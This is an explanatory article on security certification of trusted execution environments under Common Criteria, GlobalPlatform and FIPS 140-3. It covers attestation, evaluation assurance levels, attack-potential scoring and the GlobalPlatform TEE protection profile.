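# Security certification of trusted execution environments: Common Criteria, GlobalPlatform and FIPS 140-3

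## What is certified, and who issues the certificates?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that keeps code and data out of reach of the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Phones use TEEs to check fingerprints and guard payment keys. Cloud providers offer them so that customers can process confidential data on servers they don't own or control. The people who depend on this protection have little chance to inspect it themselves, because the circuits are sealed inside a chip, manufacturers keep much of the firmware (a device's built-in low-level software) secret, and cloud customers may never have physical access to the server. Security certification lets them rely on someone else's inspection. A private laboratory examines the product, and a certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's report and issues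 a certificate for a named version.

Three schemes certify TEEs or parts of them. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of almost any IT product. GlobalPlatform, an industry association that writes specifications for secure chips, runs a scheme specifically for TEEs. FIPS 140-3 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the units of hardware or software that hold keys and encrypt data. TEEs rely on such modules.

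### A TEE in a phone

TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors, divides a phone's processor into a "normal world" and a "secure world". Beniamini (2017), a researcher in Google's Project Zero security team, explained that people ordinarily use "Android" to mean only the code in the normal world. The secure world has its own small operating system, which runs trusted apps. Qualcomm and Trustonic supplied the two major secure-world operating systems in 2017. Android's developers also offer a free, open-source one called Trusty.

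Android's *Trusty TEE* gives protected video as the best-known use of a TEE. The key that decrypts the film is specific to the device. Android cannot read the key, so it passes the decryption to a trusted app that can. The normal world, where Android runs, has access only to the encrypted content. Trusty runs alongside Android on the same processor.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that has to work correctly for the arrangement to hold. In this phone, it includes the chip, the boot firmware that checks the signature on Trusty before starting it, the Trusty system and the trusted apps packaged with it. Android is outside the TCB, so a bug in Android should not expose the keys. Every new trusted app enlarges the TCB, which is why the Android project urges extreme care in writing one.

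An evaluation need not cover the whole TCB. GlobalPlatform's *TEE Certification Process* (2017) puts the chip, the boot firmware, the trusted operating system and its drivers and interfaces inside the evaluated object, and leaves the trusted apps out. A phone with a certified TEE can therefore still run a faulty trusted app that no evaluator has seen. (GlobalPlatform brought in a new version of that process in May 2021, according to GlobalPlatform's *Certification Program Updates*.)

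### A TEE in a server

Cloud servers run many virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, under a program called a hypervisor that divides the hardware among them. An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. A confidential virtual machine is a server TEE that blocks this access. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that it protects the whole guest operating system and everything on it, so customers can move existing software in without splitting it up. Some other TEEs isolate only selected parts of an application. AMD's version of the confidential virtual machine is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX; Arm and the Chinese chipmaker Hygon have their own.

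AI workloads usually need a GPU as well, and the protection then has to stretch across two chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how NVIDIA does it:

1. When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU carry out a key exchange, which leaves both with the same secret key.
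3. The GPU supplies evidence of its identity and firmware. Programs can run on it only after this check succeeds.
4. Data then passes between the two through a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory that the host can read. The sender encrypts the data before placing it there, and the receiver decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it.

With Blackwell GPUs and compatible processors, encryption on the connection itself can replace the bounce buffer.

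The TCB here has more components than the phone's, and they belong to several companies. It includes the processor and its microcode, the processor's security firmware, the GPU and its firmware, the NVIDIA driver, and whatever operating system and applications the customer installs. The hypervisor and the cloud provider's staff are outside the TCB for secrecy, though they can still switch the machine off. NVIDIA says it addresses basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the connection to the GPU, but it places denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. It therefore doesn't undertake to stop an owner with a well-equipped hardware laboratory, although TEEs are commonly described as safe even from the machine's owner.

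### Attestation, certification and the vendor's own claims

A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine can use remote attestation to check what is running. The TEE sends a signed report of its hardware, firmware and software, and the customer checks the signature and compares the contents with a list of acceptable values. The report can include a fresh challenge from the customer, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. On AMD servers, a dedicated security processor inside the chip signs the report with a key tied to the firmware version.

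According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, a valid attestation report shows that genuine AMD hardware produced it, that the firmware and microcode are particular versions, and that the virtual machine started from particular bytes, which a measurement in the report identifies. It does not show that those bytes are free of bugs, that the machine has remained uncompromised since it started, or that no secrets are leaking through side channels such as timing.

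AMD's bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes CVE-2025-54510, a vulnerability that affects SEV-SNP. AMD released the fix for the EPYC 9005 series on 26 November 2025, and a server with the fix gives a value of 5 or more for the relevant component in its attestation report. A server that gives 4 has vulnerable firmware, even though its hardware is genuine, the signature is valid and the number is accurate. The customer can discover this only by comparing the number with AMD's bulletin, which was impossible before AMD disclosed the flaw.

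The report in that example is true, but a report can also be false, because the security processor's firmware is itself part of the TCB. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the signing keys on Milan, an older generation of AMD's EPYC server chips. Once an attacker has that secret, a valid signature is weak evidence that the firmware is current.

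Certification provides evidence that a signed report cannot, and provides it earlier. Evaluators study a product's design, test it, and look for ways to break it. The certificate for Huawei's TEE product iTrustee v5.0, which appears in the certificate database sec-certs, is typical. It names the laboratory (Brightsight, in Delft), the national scheme (the Dutch one) and the depth of the examination. It applies only to that version in the configuration that Brightsight evaluated, and it doesn't show what a given phone is currently running.

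A careful customer would want both a certificate for a firmware version and an attestation report showing that the machine runs that version. After a security update, the most recent firmware is no longer the certified firmware. For instance, *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the original version of a module keeps its FIPS validation after a patch, but that validation does not cover the patched version.

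A vendor's own security claim is weaker than either. This account of the GPU relies on the NVIDIA paper, which is detailed and useful, but certifications are outside the paper's scope, and its closing notice disclaims any warranty that the contents are accurate or complete. A certificate shows that somebody other than the seller has examined the product against published rules, but it is no guarantee either. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which runs Canada's Common Criteria programme, states in *Common Criteria* that a certification is neither an endorsement nor a warranty, and it advises buyers against judging risk by certification alone.

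### Who does the work, and who pays

The vendor starts the process by deciding which product, and which parts of it, to submit, and by documenting what the product does for security. Under FIPS 140-3, the vendor also defines the boundary of the module that the laboratory will test. This gives the vendor a good deal of influence, since the laboratory doesn't examine anything outside the boundary.

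The evaluation laboratory is a private company accredited for this kind of work. In all three schemes, the vendor picks the laboratory and signs a contract with it. The laboratory studies the documents, tests the product and writes a report.

The laboratory sends its report to the certification body, which checks the work, may ask the laboratory questions, and issues the certificate if satisfied. The certification body normally publishes the result, although GlobalPlatform's 2017 rules let a vendor keep a certificate off the public list.

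The last party is the relying party, which is anyone who depends on the product, such as a bank, a cloud customer or a government agency. GlobalPlatform expects the relying party to check which security features the evaluation covered, what the evaluators assumed about the product's surroundings, and whether the certificate is "restricted", a type GlobalPlatform can issue for a product with known remaining vulnerabilities. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) requires buyers of cryptographic modules to confirm that the version they bought is the validated one.

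The vendor provides most of the money. It pays the laboratory, and in GlobalPlatform's scheme it also pays the certification body a fixed fee, due in full when the project is registered (GlobalPlatform, 2025). For FIPS 140-3, the laboratory and NIST each charge for their own part, according to NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016), and NIST does not validate a module until it has received its fees. The relying party has no part in any of these contracts.

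The vendor chooses the laboratory that evaluates its product and pays for the evaluation. The schemes have rules to limit this conflict of interest, but laboratories still depend on vendors' fees. NIST bars a laboratory from testing a module if the laboratory designed or built any part of it, wrote its original documentation, or has a financial interest in it. NIST also penalises laboratories that submit modules which do not conform. GlobalPlatform's laboratories have to renew their accreditation every two years. The certification body's review is probably the most important check, because a second set of experts reads the laboratory's report.

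Common Criteria certification bodies are generally government agencies, according to *Security evaluation of Trusted Execution Environments* (2013) by the consultancy Trusted Labs. The Common Criteria portal lists 18 countries that issue certificates under a mutual recognition agreement and another 18 that only accept them. Britain moved from issuing certificates to only accepting them in 2019, after its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that British demand was limited, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Private companies can also act as certification bodies. For example, atsec's *Common Criteria* advertises certification under EUCC, the European Union's scheme based on Common Criteria, and presents commercial certification as often faster.

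GlobalPlatform certifies TEEs in its own name but outsources the work of its certification body. An American accreditation association has found GlobalPlatform compliant with ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, according to Biometric Update's *GlobalPlatform ISO 17065-accredited to issue cybersecurity certifications*. FIPS 140-3 certificates come from the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run together. The two governments announced the programme in 1995, and it has since validated more than 5,000 modules, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

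### The three schemes side by side

| | Common Criteria | GlobalPlatform TEE certification | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object examined** | An IT product, in the parts and versions that the vendor names | A TEE, on a chip or in a finished device | A cryptographic module inside a defined boundary |
| **Rulebook** | The Common Criteria, their evaluation methodology and the vendor's own statement of claims | GlobalPlatform's TEE protection profile and evaluation methodology | ISO/IEC 19790 and 24759, with NIST's changes |
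| **Issuer** | Certification bodies in 18 countries | GlobalPlatform | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| **Levels** | Evaluation assurance levels (EAL) 1 to 7 | Basic and Enhanced, with TEEs at Enhanced | Security levels 1 to 4 |
| **Question** | Does the product meet its stated security claims? | Does the TEE meet the TEE profile? | Does the module meet the module standard? |

GlobalPlatform's scheme and Common Criteria overlap. GlobalPlatform wrote its TEE protection profile, a reusable list of threats and requirements for one type of product, in the Common Criteria format and had the first version certified under that standard. A vendor can take a TEE to a national certification body instead of to GlobalPlatform, and GlobalPlatform may accept the results case by case. Huawei took iTrustee to a national body for certification at the same assurance level that GlobalPlatform's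 profile sets.

FIPS 140-3 is much narrower and covers only cryptographic modules. A module may be a whole product or a small component of one. Validation of the encryption unit in a server chip, for example, does not establish whether the hypervisor can access a virtual machine's memory by some other path. A buyer who sees "FIPS validated" next to "confidential computing" in a brochure should check what the validated module includes.

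Common Criteria evaluates a product against its vendor's stated security claims. A vendor that claims little can meet its claims in full, and two products with the same assurance level may carry quite different claims. Trusted Labs, which sells advice on evaluations, cautioned in 2013 that the levels alone are no basis for comparing very different products, and that a comparison needs a protection profile made for that type of product.

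## How does a Common Criteria evaluation work, and what do its levels mean?

A Common Criteria evaluation starts from the security target, a document in which the vendor states its security claims. The evaluators check that these claims make sense, then check the product against them.

### From security target to certificate

A company that wants a certificate for the TEE in its phones begins by choosing the target of evaluation, the exact set of parts and versions that the certificate will cover. It might leave out the trusted apps, as GlobalPlatform does.

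The vendor then writes the security target. atsec's training slides, *Developer intro to CC* (2024), outline what it has to contain. The vendor first describes the product and defines the security problem, which consists of the threats, any organisational policies the product must enforce, and assumptions about how and where people will use it. The vendor then sets security objectives. Some are for the product, such as keeping Android from reading a trusted app's memory. Others are for the "operational environment", everything around the product, including the people who run it. Finally, the vendor turns the product's objectives into detailed requirements.

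Functional requirements describe what the product does. The vendor takes them from a catalogue in the standard, which covers functions such as access control, encryption and resistance to physical attack. Many entries have blanks for the vendor to fill in. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) gives the example of a requirement for a secure communication channel. The vendor chooses among IPsec, SSH, TLS and HTTPS, and choosing IPsec adds a requirement specific to IPsec. If the catalogue has nothing suitable, the vendor can write an "extended" requirement.

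Assurance requirements describe the evidence the vendor must provide and what the evaluators must do with it. Vendors usually choose a predefined package of these requirements, called an evaluation assurance level (EAL).

The laboratory evaluates the security target first. Its evaluators then study the design documents and manuals, examine how the company develops and delivers the product, run tests, and look for vulnerabilities. They may visit the development site to see whether staff follow the written procedures. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluators' rulebook, includes a sample checklist for such visits. In the sample, the developer has listed the entrances to its building, and the evaluators find an emergency exit that is missing from the list. (Nobody can open it from the outside, so no harm done.)

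The laboratory records its verdicts and reasons in a technical report. If the certification body accepts the report, it publishes a shorter certification report and a certificate, which contains very little. A typical entry in Combitech's *Current certifications*, a Swedish list, is for an OpenText login product certified at "EAL3 augmented with ALC_FLR.3", with no protection profile. ALC_FLR is the group of requirements on how a vendor handles security flaws. A buyer can see from this entry how deep the evaluation went, but has to read the security target to find out what it covered. Even the security target may be a trimmed version, since Common Criteria's *Publications* lists a guide to "sanitising" security targets before publication.

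A protection profile has much the same structure as a security target but covers a whole type of product. A laboratory can evaluate the profile before any vendor claims conformance to it. "Strict" conformance requires the security target to contain everything in the profile and allows additions, while "exact" conformance forbids them. "Demonstrable" conformance lets the vendor solve the same problem in an equivalent way.

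### How assumptions take threats out of scope

Common Criteria lets a vendor leave part of a product's protection to its surroundings. For example, an attacker might attach a probe to a server TEE's memory and read the data that passes. The vendor can list this as a threat and include a functional requirement to resist it, and evaluators must then examine the product's resistance. It can also list the threat but counter it with an objective for the environment, such as a locked server room. Or it can assume that attackers never get physical access, and leave the threat out.

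The evaluators try the probe only in the first case. In the others, they check the vendor's reasoning. The current rules from the Common Criteria Maintenance Board require each objective for the environment to trace back to a threat, a policy or an assumption. The evaluators then check whether the product's functions are sufficient. They assume that the environment meets its objectives, and don't inspect future customers' data centres.

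Under Common Criteria's methodology, a countermeasure in the environment can make an attack "infeasible" whatever the attacker's skill or budget. This applies at every level of evaluation, so a product could pass at EAL7 with no defence of its own against a probe.

Assuming a trustworthy operator is reasonable for most products. The owner of a firewall, for example, wants to protect it and can restrict physical access to it. The assumption is more problematic for a server TEE, which is meant to protect customers from the people who control access to the server. If the security target assumes that the data-centre operator is trustworthy, the certificate provides no evidence that the TEE protects against a dishonest one. It is therefore better to read the assumptions before the evaluation level.

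### What the evaluator receives at each level

The current standard, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven levels, each including at least as much as the one below it. The table lists the main additions at each level, the level of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), and the strength of attacker the product must withstand.

| Level | What the evaluator newly receives | What the evaluator newly does | Vulnerability analysis |
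|---|---|---|---|
| **EAL1** | The product, its manuals and a basic description of its interfaces | Tests the product and searches public sources for known weaknesses | AVA_VAN.1, Basic attacker |
| **EAL2** | A basic design, a description of the security architecture, the developer's test results | Repeats a sample of the developer's tests and analyses the design for vulnerabilities | AVA_VAN.2, Basic attacker |
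| **EAL3** | A fuller design, proof of wider testing, documents on security at the development site | Checks the controls on development, often by a site visit | AVA_VAN.2, Basic attacker |
| **EAL4** | A complete interface specification, a design broken down into modules, the source code of the security functions | Examines a subset of the code and investigates doubtful areas | AVA_VAN.3, Enhanced-Basic attacker |
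| **EAL5** | A semi-formal design, and evidence that the internals are well structured | Searches all the design evidence by a planned method | AVA_VAN.4, Moderate attacker |
| **EAL6** | A formal model of selected security policies, and a complete mapping between code and design | Reproduces the formal proofs | AVA_VAN.5, High attacker |
| **EAL7** | A formal specification and a formal high-level design | Repeats all the developer's tests | AVA_VAN.5, High attacker |

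"Source code" here includes the hardware equivalent, such as the files that describe a chip's circuits. A semi-formal description uses a restricted notation with fixed rules, and a formal one uses mathematics, so one can prove statements about it.

A laboratory can evaluate a product at EAL1 without the developer's help. The original 2022 text let the vendor skip the threats and assumptions and just list functional requirements, but the Common Criteria Maintenance Board has since corrected the table of levels so that EAL1 also includes a definition of the security problem. EAL2 requires the developer's cooperation, but should demand no more effort than good commercial practice.

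The largest practical step is probably the one to EAL4, where the vendor has to show its source code to the evaluators. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level that a vendor can likely afford to reach with an existing product. A product at EAL5 was probably designed for that level from the start. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function, because someone has to describe that function mathematically.

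Vendors can "augment" a level by adding requirements or replacing one with a stricter version, which brochures often shorten to a plus sign. "EAL4+" might mean EAL4 with a much tougher vulnerability analysis, or only with an added procedure for handling bug reports. Under the standard, vendors can't remove a requirement from a level and still claim that level.

### Deeper examination, not stronger claims

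The EALs contain only assurance requirements. Nothing in EAL5 obliges a product to encrypt memory, support attestation or resist a probe.

Suppose one server TEE is certified at EAL5 and another at EAL2. The EAL5 vendor claims only that the hypervisor cannot read a virtual machine's memory, assumes that nobody can touch the hardware, and leaves the attestation firmware outside the target of evaluation. The EAL2 vendor includes the attestation firmware and lists physical probing as a threat. The evidence for the EAL5 vendor's one claim is much better, because the laboratory read source code and planned its search for flaws. But only the EAL2 certificate is relevant to a customer who worries about forged attestation reports or a dishonest technician, and the evidence behind it is modest.

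The level partly reflects strength, because a product at a higher level must resist a more capable attacker, as the last column of the table shows. But it has to resist that attacker only where its security target claims protection.

### How evaluators look for vulnerabilities

AVA_VAN is the part of the evaluation in which the laboratory attacks the product. From AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the evaluators search more thoroughly for vulnerabilities, and the product must resist attacks that take more effort.

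Common Criteria's methodology describes the search:

- **AVA_VAN.1** is a survey of publicly known weaknesses.
- **AVA_VAN.2** adds an unstructured analysis. The evaluators go through general ways of defeating a product, such as bypassing a check or monitoring side channels, and use their experience of similar products.
- **AVA_VAN.3** is "focused". The evaluators follow up areas of concern, such as an interface so complicated that it probably contains mistakes.
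- **AVA_VAN.4** and **AVA_VAN.5** are "methodical". The evaluators decide in advance how they will search, and cover all the design evidence. The two levels differ mainly in the attacker that the product must resist.

Evaluators also draw on more public sources at higher levels. Under the methodology, evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 are expected to know about flaws from security mailing lists and bulletins, but not from particular conference papers or university theses, which are added at AVA_VAN.3. This gap is significant for TEEs because academics have found many of the attacks on them.

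AVA_VAN does not cover weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm itself at any level, because the methodology places them outside Common Criteria. Evaluators separately check whether the product implements the algorithm correctly.

GlobalPlatform's TEE profile adds its own vulnerability assessment requirement, AVA_TEE, but the principle of scoring attacks is the same.

### The attack-potential score

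Evaluators will usually find some way to attack a product, if only an impractical one, so they need a rule for which attacks count. They add up points for five factors. The more an attack demands, the higher its score, and the less it counts against the product. These are the values in Common Criteria's methodology:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| **Elapsed time**, to find the weakness and exploit it | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
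| **Expertise** | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| **Knowledge of the product** | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| **Window of opportunity**, meaning access to the product | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
| **Equipment** | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is what a developer shares with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. "Multiple experts" applies only when an attack needs expertise in quite different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. The window of opportunity includes the number of samples an attacker uses up. Fewer than ten counts as easy, and fewer than a hundred counts as moderate.

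The total determines which levels the product fails, provided that the attack succeeds:

| Score | Attack potential needed | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to .5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to .5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and .5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

### Two invented attacks on a phone's TEE

The first attack uses only software. An expert downloads the phone's firmware from the manufacturer's website, searches it for three weeks and finds that the trusted operating system does not check the length of a certain message from Android. The expert then writes an ordinary-looking app that sends an overlong message, takes control of the trusted operating system and reads its keys.

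The second attack needs a laboratory. An expert opens the phone and connects a device that briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage during start-up. If the timing is exactly right, the chip skips the signature check on its firmware and loads the attacker's version. The work takes seven weeks, destroys 30 phones, and relies on chip documentation that the manufacturer gives only to business partners.

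| Factor | Software attack | Laboratory attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks: 4 | Seven weeks: 7 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **10, Enhanced-Basic** | **24, High** |
| **Fails** | **AVA_VAN.3, .4 and .5** | **AVA_VAN.5 only** |

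The software attack would make the phone fail at EAL4 and above. The phone would pass at EAL2 or EAL3, even if the evaluators had found the flaw and knew that any app could exploit it. They would report it as a "residual vulnerability", a known weakness beyond the ability of the attacker assumed for that level. The laboratory attack would cause a failure only at EAL6 and EAL7. Evaluators would probably not mention the laboratory attack in an AVA_VAN.2 report, because FMV, the Swedish defence agency, requires evaluators in its national scheme to report residual vulnerabilities only from the next category up, here Enhanced-Basic.

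Small changes to either attack could change the result. If the expert had needed 12 days for the software attack instead of three weeks, the score would be 8 and the phone would fail at every level. The laboratory attack's score could easily rise. Under the methodology, specialised equipment counts as bespoke if separate steps of an attack need clearly different test benches. If the attacker also needed a second bench to extract a key by measuring power consumption, the score would rise to 27 and the phone would pass even AVA_VAN.5.

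The calculation also depends on where the device will be used. Nobody knows where a phone will end up, so the evaluators must assume that an attacker can take it to a laboratory. If the same chip sat in a server, and the security target assumed a guarded building, they could rate the window of opportunity as "none" and would then exclude the attack from the calculation.

The Common Criteria methodology describes the values in its scoring table as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose numbers between them. It also warns that several weaknesses may be easier to exploit together than their separate scores suggest. Evaluators often estimate what a full attack would take instead of carrying it out. The scores are best treated as a way of making expert judgements more consistent.

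Some product types have their own scoring rules. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has guidance for AVA_VAN.5 that also covers "open samples", which are test devices whose secrets the evaluators already know. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has a separate table for hardware devices with security boxes. Scores under different rules are not necessarily comparable.

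### Which countries accept the certificate?

The mutual recognition agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, gives vendors access to a global market wherever they have a product certified, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Since 2014, however, it has covered only evaluations up to EAL2 or against a "collaborative" protection profile, written jointly by an international group of governments, vendors and laboratories. If a German certificate is at EAL5 without such a profile, other members need only recognise the part that corresponds to EAL2.

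EAL2 includes AVA_VAN.2. International recognition therefore stops below the level at which the software attack above would cause a failure.

European governments wanted more than this for products such as payment cards and passports. Under a separate agreement called SOG-IS, after a group of senior officials for information security, participating countries recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4, and at higher levels for smart cards and similar devices and for hardware with security boxes.

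The EUCC has now replaced the national schemes in the EU. In the Netherlands, the national scheme stopped taking applications by 27 February 2025 and could issue certificates until 27 February 2026, according to the *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ* from TrustCB, a Dutch certification body. An EUCC certificate is valid throughout the EU, so recognition no longer depends on an agreement between governments.

The EUCC uses the same criteria and methodology but sorts certificates into two assurance levels. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482, which established the scheme, "substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or .2 and "high" to AVA_VAN.3, .4 or .5. Private certification bodies can issue certificates at "substantial", but for "high" they need a national authority's approval or delegation.

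"High" thus covers a wide range. The phone with the software flaw could get a certificate at "substantial" but not at "high". The phone with the voltage flaw could get one at "high" if its vendor aimed for AVA_VAN.3 or .4. A buyer who cares about laboratory attacks needs to look for the AVA_VAN number, because the label alone doesn't show whether the product resists them. AVA_VAN.4 and .5 are mostly available for product types for which the EU has agreed specialised evaluation documents or profiles. An amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out how the European Commission updates these documents by amending the regulation after national authorities have endorsed them.

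### Exact conformance and the American approach

The US scheme has largely abandoned EALs. The National Information Assurance Partnership, which the National Security Agency runs, accepts only products that conform exactly to a protection profile it has approved. Each profile comes with specific tests for each security function that the laboratory carries out. A report by ISO/IEC (2022) calls this approach "specification-based" evaluation and the EAL approach "attack-based" evaluation.

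Exact conformance stops an evaluation from going beyond the profile. The vendor can't add functions to its claims, and the Common Criteria Maintenance Board doesn't allow it to claim an EAL as well. This makes certificates easier to compare, because two products certified under the same profile have met the same requirements in similar tests, which is hardly ever true of two products at EAL4. But if a TEE has a valuable protection that the profile's writers didn't think of, the certificate won't cover it, and if no approved profile exists for that type of product, the vendor can't enter the scheme. The evaluators also have less freedom to pursue a suspicion.

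The attack-based approach seems to suit TEEs better, at least for now, because designs differ considerably between manufacturers and the serious failures have tended to come from ingenious attacks that a fixed list of tests would probably not have included.

### The move to CC:2022

CC:2022, published in November 2022 as the first major revision since 2017, moved exact conformance from an addendum into the main text of the standard. It also introduced "multi-assurance" evaluation, in which different parts of one product can have different assurance requirements. A buyer of a product certified this way has to check which level applies to which part. According to Common Criteria, the member organisations have declared EALs equivalent between versions.

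The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) allowed laboratories to begin most new evaluations under the old version, 3.1, until 30 June 2024, and those claiming exact conformance until 31 December 2025. A security target written for CC:2022 may still use a protection profile from the old version until 31 December 2027, so certificates that mix the two versions will be around for some time.

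The profiles have been the main source of delay. Japan's IPA, which runs the national scheme, found that new versions of the collaborative profiles were arriving too late for vendors to meet the 2025 deadline, so it accepts applications under an old exact-conformance profile for six months after the replacement appears. CCUF (2026), the Common Criteria users' forum, also reported "significant challenges" in converting profiles and security targets. EU lawmakers wrote special transition rules for three widely used profiles for security chips and Java smart cards, according to Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU law.

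In May 2026, ISO/IEC published new editions of the underlying international standards for the evaluation methodology (*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2026) and the first part of the criteria. Certification projects don't switch to new editions automatically. The entries numbered 2026 on Combitech's list still use CC:2022 and the 2022 methodology, which contains the points table used here.

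## What does the GlobalPlatform TEE profile require?

GlobalPlatform published the first version of its TEE protection profile in January 2014. It wrote the profile for mobile devices, where TEEs protect films, mobile wallets and the work data people keep on their own phones (GlobalPlatform, 2014).

Trusted Labs drafted the profile. A Thales laboratory in Toulouse evaluated version 1.2 for France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, which certified it (ANSSI, 2015). The certificate applies only to the document, because Thales checked that the profile's threats, objectives and requirements were consistent with one another and did not test any product.

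ANSSI has since extended the certificate to versions 1.2.1 (2016) and 1.3 (2020). ANSSI (2020) rated the changes in 1.3 as minor. They include definitions that were missing before, clearer terminology and a better description of software attacks. ANSSI did not examine new kinds of attack for the update. Version 1.3 was still the latest under the French certificate in 2025, according to sec-certs' *Trusted Execution Environment (référence GPD_SPE_021, version 1.2.1)*. The basic threat model is therefore more than ten years old.

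### What the TEE has to protect, and from whom

*Certification of the Trusted Execution Environment* (Lavatelli and Sibert, 2013) presented the profile to a Common Criteria conference shortly before the profile was published. The target of evaluation is all the hardware, firmware and software that provides the TEE's security, plus the guidance on using the TEE securely. Its two boundaries are the channel that carries messages to and from Android and the programming interface through which trusted apps use the TEE's services.

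The profile divides a device's life into six phases, from design through chip manufacture and assembly to everyday use. It covers threats only in the last phase, once the user has the device, so its attackers do not include a factory worker who copies keys.

The TEE has to protect its own firmware, working data and identity, and also the code, data and keys of the trusted apps, the random numbers it generates and the clock it offers them. sec-certs lists the threats by their labels in version 1.2.1. Eleven of them belong to the core profile:

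| What the attacker tries to do | Labels in the profile | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code in the TEE, disturb it, or use functions that should be unavailable | T.ROGUE_CODE_EXECUTION, T.PERTURBATION, T.ABUSE_FUNCT | Secure start-up, checks on trusted apps, isolation |
| Read secrets from the running TEE, its memory or its flash storage | T.SPY, T.RAM, T.FLASH_DUMP | Isolation, trusted storage |
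| Corrupt stored data, or copy it to another device | T.STORAGE_CORRUPTION, T.CLONE | Trusted storage tied to one TEE |
| Pose as another trusted app | T.IMPERSONATION | Identification of apps |
| Reinstall old firmware | T.TEE_FIRMWARE_DOWNGRADE | Firmware version checks |
| Learn or predict random numbers | T.RNG | A tested random number generator |

### The main functional requirements

The profile requires the TEE to isolate itself and its trusted apps from Android, the trusted apps from one another, and itself from the trusted apps. A faulty trusted app should therefore not compromise a certified TEE.

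Secure start-up uses a value fixed in the chip, usually a key or a key's fingerprint, to check that the TEE's code is genuine before it runs. The profile defines "extended" requirements for secure start-up and random number generation.

Trusted storage must keep data secret and consistent. Updates must be "atomic", meaning they happen completely or not at all, even if the battery dies halfway through. The data must also be useless on any other device. The Xuantie TEE, made by the Chinese chip designer T-Head, for example, encrypts each trusted app's data with a different key, derived from a secret in the hardware.

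Random numbers matter because keys come from them. In T-Head's product, a physical noise source seeds a NIST-approved algorithm, and the evaluators tested the quality of the output.

The profile also requires each TEE to have its own identifier. T-Head sets the root key and the material for this identifier when the chip is made. A service can use the identifier to distinguish one phone from another, but not to determine what software a phone is running.

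Finally, the TEE must give each running trusted app a clock that never goes backwards. In the core profile, this guarantee lasts only while that instance of the app is running.

### What the profile leaves to other people

GlobalPlatform's *Certificate of Security Evaluation Xuantie TEE version 1.0* (2024) comes with a 17-page report that reproduces the objectives for the environment from version 1.3. They assign work to several groups of people:

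- The device manufacturer has to follow the TEE vendor's security guidelines when it builds the TEE into a product.
- Anyone who generates or handles keys outside the TEE has to keep them secret and unaltered.
- Whoever signs trusted apps has to control the signing keys and must never give two apps the same identity.
- Developers of trusted apps have to follow the vendor's programming rules.

The programming rules address a weakness in this design. A trusted app and Android exchange data through shared memory, which Android can change at any moment. Suppose a trusted app checks that a message is 100 bytes long and then reads the length again when it copies the message. Malicious code in Android could change the length to 10,000 in between. Under the rules, developers should read shared data only once, by copying it into private memory, and then check the copy. The TEE cannot enforce this,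 so an app that doesn't follow this rule could be vulnerable even on a certified TEE.

### Optional modules for time, rollback and debugging

ANSSI certified the core profile alone and in three combinations with two optional modules. A vendor can choose any of the four.

The "Time and Rollback" module protects against an attacker who restores old data. For example, a banking app might allow five attempts at a PIN and record the number of failures in trusted storage. An attacker could copy the phone's flash memory, make four guesses, restore the copy and start again. The restored data is genuine and correctly encrypted for that phone, so ordinary trusted storage may accept it after a restart. The module requires the TEE to detect that the data has been rolled back. It also requires a clock that keeps going forwards across restarts, which an app would need to enforce the expiry date on a film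 rental.

Without the module, version 1.2.1 covers rollback only through an assumption and a matching objective for the environment. A buyer whose application depends on counters or expiry dates should check that the certificate includes the module.

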